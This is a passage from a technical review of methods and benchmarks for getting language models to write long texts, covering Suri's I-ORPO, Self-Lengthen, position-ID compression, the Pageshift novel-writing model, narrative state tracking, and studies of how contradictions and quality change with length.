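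Each training example therefore has one text $y$, a correct instruction $x_w$ and a corrupted instruction $x_l$. The training method, I-ORPO, adapts an existing method called odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no frozen reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \frac{o_l}{o_w}\right)\right], \qquad o_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

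Here $p_w$ is the probability of the text under the correct instruction, $p_l$ is its probability under the corrupted one, and $o_w$ and $o_l$ are the corresponding odds.

The SFT part makes the human text more likely under the correct instruction. The second part, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.4, widens the gap between the text's odds under the two instructions. ORPO averages over tokens, so each probability is like a typical token's. If $p_w$ is 0.5 and $p_l$ is 0.2, the odds are 1 and 0.25, and the second part contributes log 1.25, or 0.22, before weighting. If the instruction had no effect on the probabilities, the odds would be equal and the contribution would be 0.69.

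I-ORPO avoids the need for a second long text in each example, but it also limits what the model can learn. Its negative examples are always good texts paired with the wrong request. Because none of these texts are repetitive, padded or self-contradictory, the preference term trains the model to follow instructions but gives it no direct evidence about what goes wrong in long writing.

### What the Suri models wrote

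Pham and colleagues trained two main versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model. Suri-SFT used plain SFT with varying numbers of constraints per instruction, and Suri-I-ORPO used the loss above with one constraint per instruction. A third version used plain SFT with one constraint per instruction, so it is the closest comparison for judging what I-ORPO added. The test prompts asked for 5,000 tokens.

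| | Average tokens | Responses that repeat a 5-word phrase | Responses that repeat a 10-word phrase | Correct instruction recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | about 1,100 | 12% | 1% | 62.5% |
| Suri-SFT | about 4,800 | 29% | 3% | 81.2% |
| SFT with single constraints | 4,007 | 32% | 4% | 76% |
| Suri-I-ORPO | 5,102 | 24% | 3% | 98.4% |

A phrase counts as repeated if it occurs at least three times in the response. Longer texts have more chances to repeat a phrase, so a doubling from 12% to 24% is modest for a text almost five times as long. Mixtral, a larger model from the same developer, repeated phrases in 31% of its responses while averaging only about 1,500 tokens. The Suri models' repetition rate also did not rise after the first 2,048 tokens. However, the count misses ideas repeated in different words, which human readers did notice in Suri-SFT's texts.

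When Pham and colleagues increased training from one pass over the data to five, the responses grew longer but repeated more phrases. They therefore settled on two passes.

The last column of the table shows how often a model gave a human text a higher probability under the correct instruction than under the corrupted one, when each instruction had one constraint. I-ORPO trains models to do this, and Suri-I-ORPO did it almost every time. But the training hardly improved how well the model followed constraints when writing. Two annotators checked 30 responses from each model against 321 constraints and found that Suri-I-ORPO fully satisfied 68% and Suri-SFT 67%, while each failed 16%.

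The annotators did prefer the way Suri-I-ORPO worked the constraints into its texts. It won 72% of comparisons on coherence, 73% on informativeness and 67% on enjoyment. These figures are uncertain because the two annotators agreed with each other about as often as expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.0 and 0.1). Both could still favour the same model overall while disagreeing about individual texts, but a sample of only 30 texts is weak evidence of an overall preference. LLM judges were no substitute for the annotators, since GPT-4o matched the human majority on whether a text met a constraint only 39% of the time.

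Annotators also complained that Suri-SFT's stories stopped before reaching an ending. Pham and colleagues attributed this to having shortened the training texts, many of which lost their original endings. The shortening can't be the whole explanation, since Suri-I-ORPO trained on the same shortened texts and usually ended its stories properly. The Pageshift model, discussed next, avoids such cuts by training on whole novels.

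The claim that the extra length reduced quality only slightly has weak support, because no human compared the Suri models with the original Mistral. On LongWriter's benchmark, Bai and colleagues gave Suri-I-ORPO 53.5 for quality, the lowest score of any model they tested. Half of that benchmark is in Chinese, while Suri's training texts were all in English, which may explain part of the low score. *HelloBench* (2024), another benchmark for long writing, found that both Suri-I-ORPO and a LongWriter model wrote far longer texts of lower quality, and that the problem was larger for Suri-I-ORPO.

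### A Generator and an Extender

*Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts* (Quan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses only an ordinary chat model and some example requests for long writing, without human texts or a stronger model. One copy of the model, the Generator, writes a draft, and a second copy, the Extender, turns the draft into a longer version of the same text.

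Asking for a longer version in one go soon stops working, because the Extender has the same limit on output length as any other chat model. Self-Lengthen gets around this in two stages:

1. The Extender receives only the first half of the draft and expands it to about the length of the whole draft.
2. The software cuts off the last third of that expansion. The Extender then receives the entire original draft, with the remaining two thirds in place as the start of its answer, and continues from there to the end.

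The cut removes any premature conclusion, and the remaining text shows the Extender how much detail to add. The Extender also has less to write because much of the longer version already exists.

The software repeats this process up to three times per draft. It discards results that are less than 20% longer than the draft, repeat phrases heavily, lack final punctuation or switch languages. To favour longer responses, it also drops each response with probability $2(1-r)^3$, capped at 1, where $r$ is the response's rank by length, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest. A response of median length has a 25% chance of being dropped, and the shortest fifth are always dropped.

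Self-Lengthen then trains both models with SFT. The Generator learns to write the long version directly from the request, while the Extender learns to produce it from a draft with 15% of the lines missing, which trains it to fill gaps. The next round uses both retrained models.

Here is a 1,000-word draft in numbers, assuming one pass per round and exact doubling:

| Round | Draft | First half | First half expanded | Part kept | Final text |
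|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 words | 500 | 1,000 | 667 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 words | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,333 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 words | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,667 | 8,000 |

The 2,000-word draft in round 2 is a new text. The Generator can write it in one go because it was trained on the results of round 1. Quan and colleagues measured about the same growth, from an average of 1,000 words to about 8,000 after three rounds. They then gathered the texts from all the rounds, had the original model add a suitable length to each request, and used the pairs of requests and texts as SFT data.

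### What expansion adds to a story

Quan and colleagues printed one example in full, a story about a boy called Max who finds a magical book in his attic. Three passes within a single round lengthened it from 553 words to 1,071, then 1,325 and then 1,538. The first pass nearly doubled the story, but the third added only 16%.

Max finds the book after about 60 words in the first draft and after nearly 500 in the last, which is almost the length of the entire first draft. The new material describes the town, the house, the weather, Max's nickname and the contents of the attic. The plot has no new turn, and the moral is the same. The last draft also repeats a phrase within a few lines, where both the trunk and the book draw Max in with an "otherworldly allure".

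One story isn't enough to show how common this is, but the method makes it more likely. The Extender is prompted to add richer detail and more subheadings, and not to continue the text. This works for a report whose first draft skipped important facts, but it dilutes a story that has too few events. None of the filters would detect the dilution, since the sentences are mostly new and the punctuation is correct.

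### The same models trained on three sources

The Self-Lengthen study compared three kinds of long examples by training two chat models on each. The first was back-translated data from 3,000 Suri texts and 3,000 Chinese web texts. GPT-4o wrote the second from an outline, as in LongWriter, and Self-Lengthen produced the third. To make the comparison fair, Quan and colleagues added lengths to the requests in all three.

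Self-Lengthen tested its models on LonGen, its own set of 240 requests for 2,000 to 8,000 words. A response gets full marks for length if it falls within the requested range and nothing if it is shorter than half the minimum. GPT-4o scored the quality.

| Source of long examples | Qwen2-7B length | Qwen2-7B quality | Llama 3.1-8B length | Llama 3.1-8B quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 81.7 | 2.4 | 79.4 |
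| Human texts, back-translated | 58.3 | 85.7 | 18.5 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o with an outline | 58.5 | 85.5 | 49.4 | 82.9 |
| Self-Lengthen | 60.5 | 85.8 | 51.6 | 83.4 |

With Qwen2, the three sources performed about equally. Each raised the judge's creativity score by eight or nine points and lowered the clarity score by about two. With Llama, the model trained on human texts often repeated itself, and its quality fell sharply. Quan and colleagues suspected that the two models' different pretraining or the different software used to train them was responsible, but the cause remains unknown.

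In LongWriter's failed experiment with back-translation, the model scored zero for length on the longest requests, while Qwen2 with back-translated data scored 62.9 on requests for 4,000 to 6,000 words. Quan and colleagues found that the Suri and LongWriter datasets worked much worse before they added suitable lengths to the requests. Missing lengths may explain part of LongWriter's failure, although Quan and colleagues also started from a finished chat model, which the LongWriter team did not.

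Human raters preferred Self-Lengthen's training texts to the other two kinds, but they scored only 15 examples per method. To save the raters time, each response came with a summary of about 400 words and a short analysis, both from GPT-4o. Expansion is likely to cause padding, which these summaries hide because a padded text and a dense one can have the same summary.

Suri and Self-Lengthen differ more clearly in the resources they need than in their scores. Suri's instructions cost about $2,000, or ten cents per text, and the texts were free to collect. Copyright is a larger problem than the expense, and Pham and colleagues released only titles and identifiers for the published books. Self-Lengthen requires no payment to an outside provider but uses more computation. Each round produces seven pieces of writing per example (one draft, then two from each of three passes), after which both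 models are retrained.

Each source also introduces its own flaws. Web pages contain stray menus and code, which Pham and colleagues tried to filter out by rejecting any page with a curly bracket or the word "javascript". Text generated by GPT-4o tends to end every part with a summary. Expanded text keeps the original model's weaknesses, spread over more words, and the expansion process uses no outside source to correct factual errors.

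Developers can mix these sources. Quan and colleagues at Alibaba wrote that the company's Qwen2.5 models adopted Self-Lengthen and went from a maximum output of 1,000 words to 8,000. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) cites their work but describes back-translation, in which a model wrote requests for long pretraining texts, the team added length limits, and Qwen2 filtered out poor pairs. The report gives the new maximum as 8,192 tokens, or about 5,400 words.

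### Hundreds of examples instead of thousands

A developer may also need far fewer long examples than any of these projects made. Chen and colleagues cut LongWriter-6k to the 666 examples whose responses matched the stated length. Some of the responses they rejected were refusals on safety grounds.

They tried the small set on three finished chat models, together with 20 ordinary examples for every long one. These are the scores on LongWriter's benchmark before and after:

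| | Length before | Length after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 48.9 | 75.6 | 85.9 | 83.4 |
| GLM-4-9B-chat | 52.8 | 77.4 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 81.2 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

Qwen2.5 had an extra round of training on the 666 examples alone. In all three models, length improved greatly and quality fell slightly. The ordinary examples helped even with length, as Qwen2 reached only 70.4 without them.

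Chen and colleagues describe the 666 examples as high-quality data, but their filter only compares word counts, so it would keep a response of the right length that repeated the same points in every section. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a few hundred examples can teach a chat model to connect a number in the request with the length of its response.

### Changing the position numbers

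*PIC* (Que and Rong, 2025) lengthens responses without new training examples. Most current open models encode a token's position $m$ by rotating its internal vectors through angles proportional to $m$. When the model relates one token to another, only the difference between their positions matters. The paper's method, position ID compression, shrinks these differences, so the model processes a long text as if it were shorter and tends to write more before it stops.

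Dividing every position by two puts neighbouring words half a step apart, a spacing that never occurred in training. This corrupted about half the responses from two of the three tested models, mostly through endless repetition. Dynamic PIC works better because it keeps normal spacing for the first few tokens and the most recent 200, and compresses only the middle. In a text of 3,204 tokens with fourfold compression, the middle 3,000 tokens take up 750 positions, so the whole text appears to be about 950 tokens long. When Que and Rong compressed the recent tokens too, 78% of responses became corrupted, which shows how much the model relies on exact distances between nearby words.

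With fourfold compression, Llama 3.1-8B's responses on part of HelloBench grew from 1,024 words to 1,381, and fewer than 1% were corrupted. Sixteenfold compression lengthened them to 1,938 words but corrupted 24%. Que and Rong put the safe gain at about 1.5 times. Their quality scores leave out the corrupted responses, so stronger compression looks better than it would to a user.

SFT on LongWriter-6k alone produced outputs of 4,342 words, and adding Dynamic PIC, a compression method, raised this to 5,033, almost five times the original length. Most of the increase therefore came from the training examples. For one model, GLM-4-9B-chat, Dynamic PIC had a larger effect on reliability, reducing the rate of corrupted responses from 15% with SFT alone to 3%.

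Que and Rong trained on long examples alone, and the models got worse at other tasks. After plain SFT, Llama's score fell from 66 to 46 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 81 to 65 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model trained with Dynamic PIC but run with normal positions did a little better, scoring 55 and 67.

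## The Pageshift model: training on whole novels

Suri's human texts stopped at about 5,000 words, and many were cut off before the end. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a model on whole novels instead. They back-translated the requests, as in Suri, but added a detailed plan between the request and the text, because a request of a few hundred words contains very little of what happens in chapter 20. All four authors work for Pageshift Entertainment, which develops fiction-writing models, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

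### From a finished novel to a plan

The team took about 6,000 public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. Qwen3-32B, an open language model, summarised 300 of the most downloaded ones, starting with scenes and ending with the whole book. For the other 5,700, a smaller, faster model trained on those summaries summarised the scenes and chapters, which takes most of the computation.

The summarising has three steps:

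1. The model divides each chapter into scenes, using changes of setting, time, viewpoint or purpose as a guide. It scores every scene from 0 to 100 on action, dialogue, world-building, exposition, romance, erotic content and pacing, and then summarises it in short bullet points.
2. From the scene summaries, it writes a summary of the chapter. It also lists the active characters and describes the prose style without mentioning names or plot.
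3. From the chapter material, it extracts the story arcs, character profiles, the rules of the fictional world and about 35 points on style.

The scores keep information that summaries tend to lose. A reader might learn from a summary that two sisters quarrel, and the dialogue score shows that the quarrel is almost all conversation.

Finally, the model writes a preview of the book, with a title, a pitch of 90 to 130 words and seven tags. It also writes a request that a user might have typed to get this book. Language models tend to write such requests much alike, so the software first picks a random length, phrasing style, layout and sometimes a few spelling mistakes for the model to follow. Zierstek and colleagues call everything between the request and the novel's text the planning scaffold.

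### Training in the opposite direction

Each training example presents these pieces in reverse order. The request comes first, followed by the preview, the book plan, a plan for chapter 1 and the original text of chapter 1. Each later chapter follows, with its own plan, scene breakdown and original text. Chapter 1 comes early so that a user can abandon a poor book before paying for the rest.

The team trained Ministral 3 14B, an open model, with plain SFT on everything after the request, so the model learns to write the plans as well as the prose. They chose a pretrained model without chat training because chatbots learn to be honest and direct, while a novelist has to withhold information and write convincing liars. The choice was only partly successful. The pretraining data probably included instructions and answers, since the model could still solve about half the mathematics problems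 in GSM8K after its training on novels.

The examples are far longer than any discussed so far:

| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| All examples together | 649.1 million |
| Average example | 106,940 |
| Median example | 88,983 |
| Longest example | 1,255,497 |
| Limit during training | 262,144 |

The novels' text makes up 60.4% of these tokens, the planning scaffold 39.4% and the requests 0.2%. An average example therefore has about 65,000 tokens of novel and 42,000 of plan. In LongWriter's experiment with plans in the training responses, the plan was a short list of parts. Here it is about two thirds as long as the book, which leaves less room for prose. At the same proportions, an example at the training limit has room for about 158,000 tokens of novel, or 105,000 words.

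The software cuts off whatever exceeds the limit. This affects 257 books, about 4% of the collection, which lose their endings.

### Seven tests of a first chapter

Zierstek and colleagues wrote 360 test requests, 240 for original fiction and 120 for fan fiction. Most were for modern genres, such as cyberpunk, that the old books in the training data didn't cover. The team thought LLM judges couldn't tell good fiction from bad, so they used a language model only to extract details such as goals, obstacles and open questions. They then applied fixed rules to these details to determine whether a chapter passed each of seven tests based on narrative theory.

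The table shows the share of chapters that passed. The last column gives the best result among three open models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6).

| Test | Pageshift | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The setup becomes a live problem | 34.4% | 18.9% | 22.8% | 43.7% |
| The same goal stays active | 31.4% | 18.6% | 37.8% | 44.0% |
| A blocked goal triggers a response | 74.0% | 25.3% | 51.4% | 63.8% |
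| The mystery remains unresolved | 32.3% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 15.9% |
| The initial situation is clear | 80.3% | 78.6% | 86.9% | 94.2% |
| Viewpoint control holds | 88.5% | 86.9% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Local need motivates exposition | 15.8% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 14.2% |

The Pageshift model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests, although two of those leads were only about six chapters out of 360. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on four tests and lost on three. The paper's abstract mentions only these two competing models. An appendix adds the open models, and among all the models compared, the Pageshift model leads on three tests.

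This comparison covers at most the first twelve paragraphs of each first chapter, so it provides no evidence about the quality of a whole novel. No human readers took part.

The rules are also narrower than their names suggest. A chapter passes the mystery test if it raises an important question and a follow-up question appears within two paragraphs, even if the last page of the chapter answers everything. Exposition counts only when a character delivers it in dialogue almost immediately after someone needs it, so explanation through narration fails. The blocked-goal test requires an obstacle in the preview and an active character in the first four paragraphs, but the two can come from different storylines. A chapter could pass if the preview is about a detective who must clear her name and the opening shows a cook struggling to light a stove.

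Two of the tests, on the setup and the blocked goal, depend on the preview. These two tests account for half of the wins over Claude Opus 4.8. The Pageshift model had learned from thousands of examples to write previews with a conflict and stakes, but Zierstek and colleagues don't explain how they obtained previews for the other models.

They suggest that chatbots do badly on mystery because their training rewards answering questions. This explanation is plausible given the size of the gap, but it can't account for all of the results, because the open models are also general-purpose assistants and one of them came within two points of the Pageshift model on exposition.

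### Requirements lost along the way

The team also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each stage of the writing followed the one before it. They converted the ratings so that 1 became 0% and 7 became 100%.

| | Request to preview | Preview to book plan | Book plan to chapter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fiction | 93.7% | 54.2% | 39.2% |
| Fan fiction | 86.0% | 28.1% | 31.1% |

These percentages are ratings, so 54.2% doesn't mean the plan kept 54.2% of the requirements. The last column may exaggerate the problem, because a first chapter should carry out only a small part of the plan for a whole book. The middle column is more worrying, because a book plan has room for everything in the much shorter preview, yet the model still dropped or changed a good deal of it.

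A separate measurement compared each chapter with its own plan. Chapter 1 scored 73.1% and chapter 2 scored 65.4%. Later scores generally declined, ranging from 37.2% to 65.5%, and the last chapter measured scored 50.8%. Zierstek and colleagues attribute part of the drop from chapter 1 to chapter 2 to the order of the stages, since the plan for chapter 1 comes directly from the book plan. They consider the later scores too low for reliable book-length writing. The averages for late chapters may rest on fewer books, since books differ in their number of chapters.

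The plans were still available to the model when it departed from them. These models are transformers, in which attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. While the Pageshift model was writing a chapter, roughly half of its attention typically went to material from before that chapter, and it still attended strongly to the plans late in a book. It was therefore still using the plans in some way, but attention weights can't show whether it used them correctly.

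In very long runs, the model eventually enters a repetition loop that it cannot leave, because each repetition makes the next one more likely. It therefore can't reliably finish a book at its full training length. Zierstek and colleagues don't give the length at which the loop usually begins. The model's training examples ran to 262,144 tokens, so training on long examples, which worked for LongWriter, is not enough at this scale.

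### Tracking the story from outside the model

If a character acquires a limp in chapter 5 that no plan mentions, the Pageshift model's only record of it is the text of chapter 5, among tens of thousands of other tokens. NSTAgent, the system presented in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026), keeps a separate record of such details. It works with existing models and needs no training.

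A model first writes a premise and a chapter outline, which then stays fixed. It writes the chapters one at a time and updates a "narrative state" after each one. The state has three parts:

- for each character, a snapshot of their location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition, which the model replaces when something changes
- past events that are missing from the outline and may matter later
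- future requirements, such as a planted clue or a promised confrontation, which stay on the list until a chapter resolves them

Suppose a widow hides a letter inside a clock in chapter 4. The model records the event and adds a requirement that someone find the letter. That requirement appears in the prompt for every later chapter until someone finds it.

For each chapter, the model receives the user's request, the outline and the state, but none of the earlier prose, whereas AgentWrite included all of it. The model can still reread earlier chapters up to three times and search up to five times per chapter, and it can correct up to three passages. The software rejects any chapter that misses its target length by more than 20%. After 100,000 words, the state held about a dozen characters, fewer than ten open requirements and 120 to 160 past events.

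Wan and Chen compared this with a rolling summary, which the model rewrites after every chapter. They used two recent models as writers, and an LLM judge counted contradictions. These are the numbers per 10,000 words:

| Length of story | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, state | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
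| 20,000 words | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 words | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

At 100,000 words, tracking the state reduced contradictions by 39% with one writer and 23% with the other. The judge's ratings of writing quality stayed between 8.9 and 9.3 out of 10 for both methods at all lengths. A 100,000-word story by DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $1.32 with the state and $1.39 with the summary.

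The judge counted only contradictions that appeared in roughly the last 10,000 words, checking them against the entire story. Wan and Chen had found that it missed too many when searching a whole story at once. With an earlier version of their system, it reported 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words and only 9.3 in stories five times as long, which would have made the longer stories look more consistent for their length. The narrower count is fairer, but it leaves out contradictions within the first nine tenths of a 100,000-word novel. If the rate in the last part held throughout, the novel would contain about 70 contradictions.

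The judge belongs to the same family as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and may favour that model's writing. Any such bias matters less when comparing the two methods, since each writer used both.

It is less clear which part of NSTAgent caused the improvement. Wan and Chen mainly credit the state, because GPT-5.6 Luna rarely searched earlier chapters and still improved. In a test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 20,000 words, removing the state raised the count from 8.4 to 9.4, but removing the tools for rereading, searching and correcting raised it to 9.8. For that model, access to the exact earlier text was at least as useful as the state.

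These results can't be compared directly with the Pageshift model's, because the two studies used different models and measured different things. They do suggest that a story need not steadily lose consistency as it grows, at least when software divides the work into chapters and gives the model a short, current record each time. Writing a whole story in one response remains unreliable even at modest lengths. When Wan and Chen asked for 10,000 words in a single response, only 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts and 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's came within 20% of the target.

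### Comparing outline methods

NSTAgent and the Pageshift model both depend on an outline, but a better outline may not produce a better text. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) scored outlines and finished texts separately. The study covered seven methods, four with an outline stage and three without, at three sizes that Song calls single chapter, multi-chapter and whole book.

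No method was best at every size. SuperWriter, which sets a word count for each paragraph in its outline, scored highest on single chapters, with 6.8 out of 10. On whole books it scored 5.9, below the 6.2 for a plain request with no outline. Scores for outlines and for the texts written from them had rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. A moderate correlation would fit the Pageshift results, in which the model departed from its detailed plans.

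But the evidence is weak. Each of these scores averages only three texts, and the same model wrote and judged all of them. The methods extracted their outlines from existing texts, which is a different task from planning a new text, and several ran with parts missing or switched off. The "whole books" averaged at most 28,000 characters, or about 5,000 words if in English. Song's two summaries of outline quality also contradict each other, since a method called CogWriter is second of the seven in one and last at every size in the other.

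## Four tests of whether quality falls as text gets longer

NSTAgent relied on software outside the model to keep long stories consistent. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how length affects quality, mostly without such software. Contradictions and factual errors increase with length, while an LLM judge's ratings of the whole text hardly change. The studies measured different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results.

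### Contradictions in stories

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave each model 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini then searched each story for passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted both sides of every contradiction it reported. In one story, a man's eyes are blue in the sixth paragraph and emerald, like his twin's, in the seventeenth.

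| | Average words | Contradictions per story | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Suri-I-ORPO | 4,279 | 0.60 | 2.45 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o averaged the same number of contradictions per story, although GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. The choice of model can therefore matter more than length.

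Within a single model, the number of contradictions rose roughly in a straight line with length. The correlation $r$, which is 1 when all points lie on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear trend, was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A lower $r$ means that the points are more scattered, not that contradictions rise more slowly. Only 133 of Claude's 1,998 stories had fewer than 5,000 words, so there were also few short ones to compare with the rest.

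A straight line is what a constant error rate produces. If a model makes $\lambda$ contradictions per word, a story of $w$ words has $\lambda w$ of them on average, and the last page is no worse than the first. If contradictions also occur independently of one another, the chance of a story without any is $e^{-\lambda w}$. With a rate of 0.5 per 10,000 words, this gives:

| Words | Expected contradictions | Chance of none |
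|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 40,000 | 2 | 14% |

A reader who wants a flawless story is therefore worse off with a longer one, even if the writing never gets worse.

The rate of contradictions may even fall with length. Li and colleagues computed it for each story and averaged the results, so a short story counts as much as a long one. Dividing a model's average contradictions by its average length instead counts every word equally. This lowers the rate from 0.52 to 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 2.45 to 1.40 for Suri-I-ORPO. The rate weighted by word can only be lower if longer stories had fewer contradictions per word, and it was lower for 19 of the 21 models in the main comparison. One possible reason is that o4-mini missed more contradictions in longer stories, as Wan and Chen's judge did.

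The positions of the contradictions don't suggest that quality collapses towards the end either. For six of the seven types measured, the average contradiction came between a third and halfway through the story. The seventh type, shifts in narrative viewpoint, came earlier, at an average of 12% of the way through. Contradictions about geography were the furthest from the passages they contradicted, with an average gap of 31% of the story, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story.

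Contradictions also tended to appear where the model's next-word predictions were less certain. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In two small Qwen models, it was higher in the contradictory passages than in the stories overall, by 12% in one model and 19% in the other. Software could use such a rise to flag passages for checking, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

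When another model planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories to test o4-mini, o4-mini found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found less than a fifth of the errors. Because o4-mini missed nearly half the planted errors, the true error rates are probably higher than the table suggests, but some of its reports are also doubtful. In one of the paper's examples, it reported a change of viewpoint because a first-person narrator described a trembling cabin, though such a narrator can describe that.

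### The same request repeated

Most benchmarks score one response per request, including two that are both named LongGenBench. According to He and colleagues, the one from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2024) turns existing question sets into tasks that need a single long answer, and the one from Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025) tests how well models follow complex instructions in texts of up to about 32,000 tokens. Li and colleagues report that models struggled on the second benchmark at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

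VOLTBench, a benchmark built by He and colleagues, measures how much response length varies when a user repeats the same request. They sent each request five times and divided the standard deviation of the lengths by the mean length. The main test asked for 100 sections and 20,000 words in total. An LLM judge scored the stories. A second task asked for a library of Python functions, and a program checked whether its sections were correct.

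| | Average words | Variation in length | Sections written | Correct code sections | Judge's story score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 34% | 7 | 85% | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 9% | 4 | 35% | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 17% | 10 | 99.8% | 86.7 |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45% | 45 | 33% | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with GLoBo | 15,651 | 14% | 88 | 100% | 86.7 |

LongWriter-8B wrote by far the most of any model run without GLoBo, the paper's decoding method. It also had the lowest story score, and two thirds of its code sections failed. In the setting where its output length varied most, the standard deviation was 103% of the mean.

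Low variation in length does not by itself show that a model is reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output length varied by only 1.9% because it stopped after about 176 words every time. Other models skipped ahead. When asked for a 40-day diary, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a fantasy story that jumped from chapter 10 to chapter 40.

GLoBo needs no training. It changes some of the raw scores from which the software calculates each token's probability. If $s_j$ is the raw score of token $j$, the new score is

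$$s'_j = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j \text{ would end the text before the last section, or begin a stock closing phrase} \\ s_j + \beta & \text{if } j \text{ belongs to the next heading and the current section has reached its length} \\ s_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A score of $-\infty$ makes a token impossible. Adding $\beta$ to a token's score multiplies its odds by $e^{\beta}$, so a bonus of 5 would multiply the odds of the next heading by about 148. When a section reaches its target length, GLoBo waits for a full stop or a line break before applying the bonus, to avoid cutting off a sentence. If neither comes within about 100 tokens, it applies the bonus anyway.

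LongWriter had found that blocking the end-of-text token alone led to repetition. GLoBo also moves the model on to a new heading every few hundred words, which probably explains much of its success. For texts without headings, it makes a full stop or line break more likely at checkpoints about every 300 to 500 tokens. On the longest requests in LongWriter's benchmark, this version scored 89.9 for length and 86.8 for quality, compared with 80.3 and 77.3 for LongWriter-9B.

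According to the paper's abstract, GLoBo made the base model's output 148% longer and 69% less variable, but those figures match a comparison with LongWriter-8B. Compared with Qwen2.5-7B, its actual base model, GLoBo made the output 35 times as long and reduced variation by less than a fifth. The judge's story score didn't change. Three human raters who didn't know which model wrote which text gave GLoBo 8.2 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 7.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.5 for LongWriter-8B. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher, at 8.7, but its stories averaged only 1,198 words in the main test.

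The broad finding that these models stopped early is more reliable than any single figure, because some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Llama 3.1-8B reaches 1.7% of the requested length in one table and 48.3% in another. An appendix describes LongWriter-8B as accurately matching targets of up to 100,000 tokens, although it wrote less than a third of the 20,000 words requested in the main test. A check with no randomness in token selection gave exactly the same average lengths as the main test, which is hard to explain.

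### Ratings from 16 words to 8,192

Zhang and colleagues designed LIFEBench mainly to test whether models write the length a user requests. It has 10,800 prompts, with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, or characters in Chinese. Its length score is much stricter than LongWriter's. If $d$ is the difference between the actual and requested length, divided by the requested length, a response to a request for an exact length scores

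$$S = \begin{cases} 100\, e^{5d} & \text{if } d < 0 \\ 100\, e^{-2d} & \text{if } d \geq 0 \end{cases}$$

A response of half the requested length scores 8 on this benchmark and 50 on LongWriter's scale, and one of twice the requested length scores 14 and 67, respectively. This difference helps explain why the LongWriter models scored around 80 on their own benchmark but did poorly on this one. None of the 26 models consistently scored above 40 on requests for 4,096 words or more.

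Models were poor at counting their own words. When asked to add a word count to each response, GLM-4-9B-chat gave the number the user had requested, regardless of how many words it had written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning did better by drafting first, but this took a lot of extra text. In response to one request for 8,192 words, it wrote 9,624 words of reasoning before an 8,961-word story.

Another test complicates LongWriter's claim that SFT examples set the limit on length. Zhang and colleagues gave four pretrained models, with no SFT or preference training, a prompt that included example exchanges and asked for 8,192 words. The models' average lengths ranged from 567 to 1,090 words. GLM-4-9B, the base model LongWriter used, had the shortest average. The example exchanges may have encouraged short answers, but the tendency to stop early seems to begin before SFT.

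For the quality test, GPT-4o rated responses from 20 models on LongWriter's criteria, leaving out reading experience and again ignoring length. Quality often peaked at requests for 512 or 1,024 words and then slipped, usually by less than a point out of 10. These are averages of the five ratings for some of the models:

| Requested words | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.16 | 9.47 | 8.79 | 9.19 |
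| GPT-4o | 9.27 | 9.08 | 9.04 | 8.99 |
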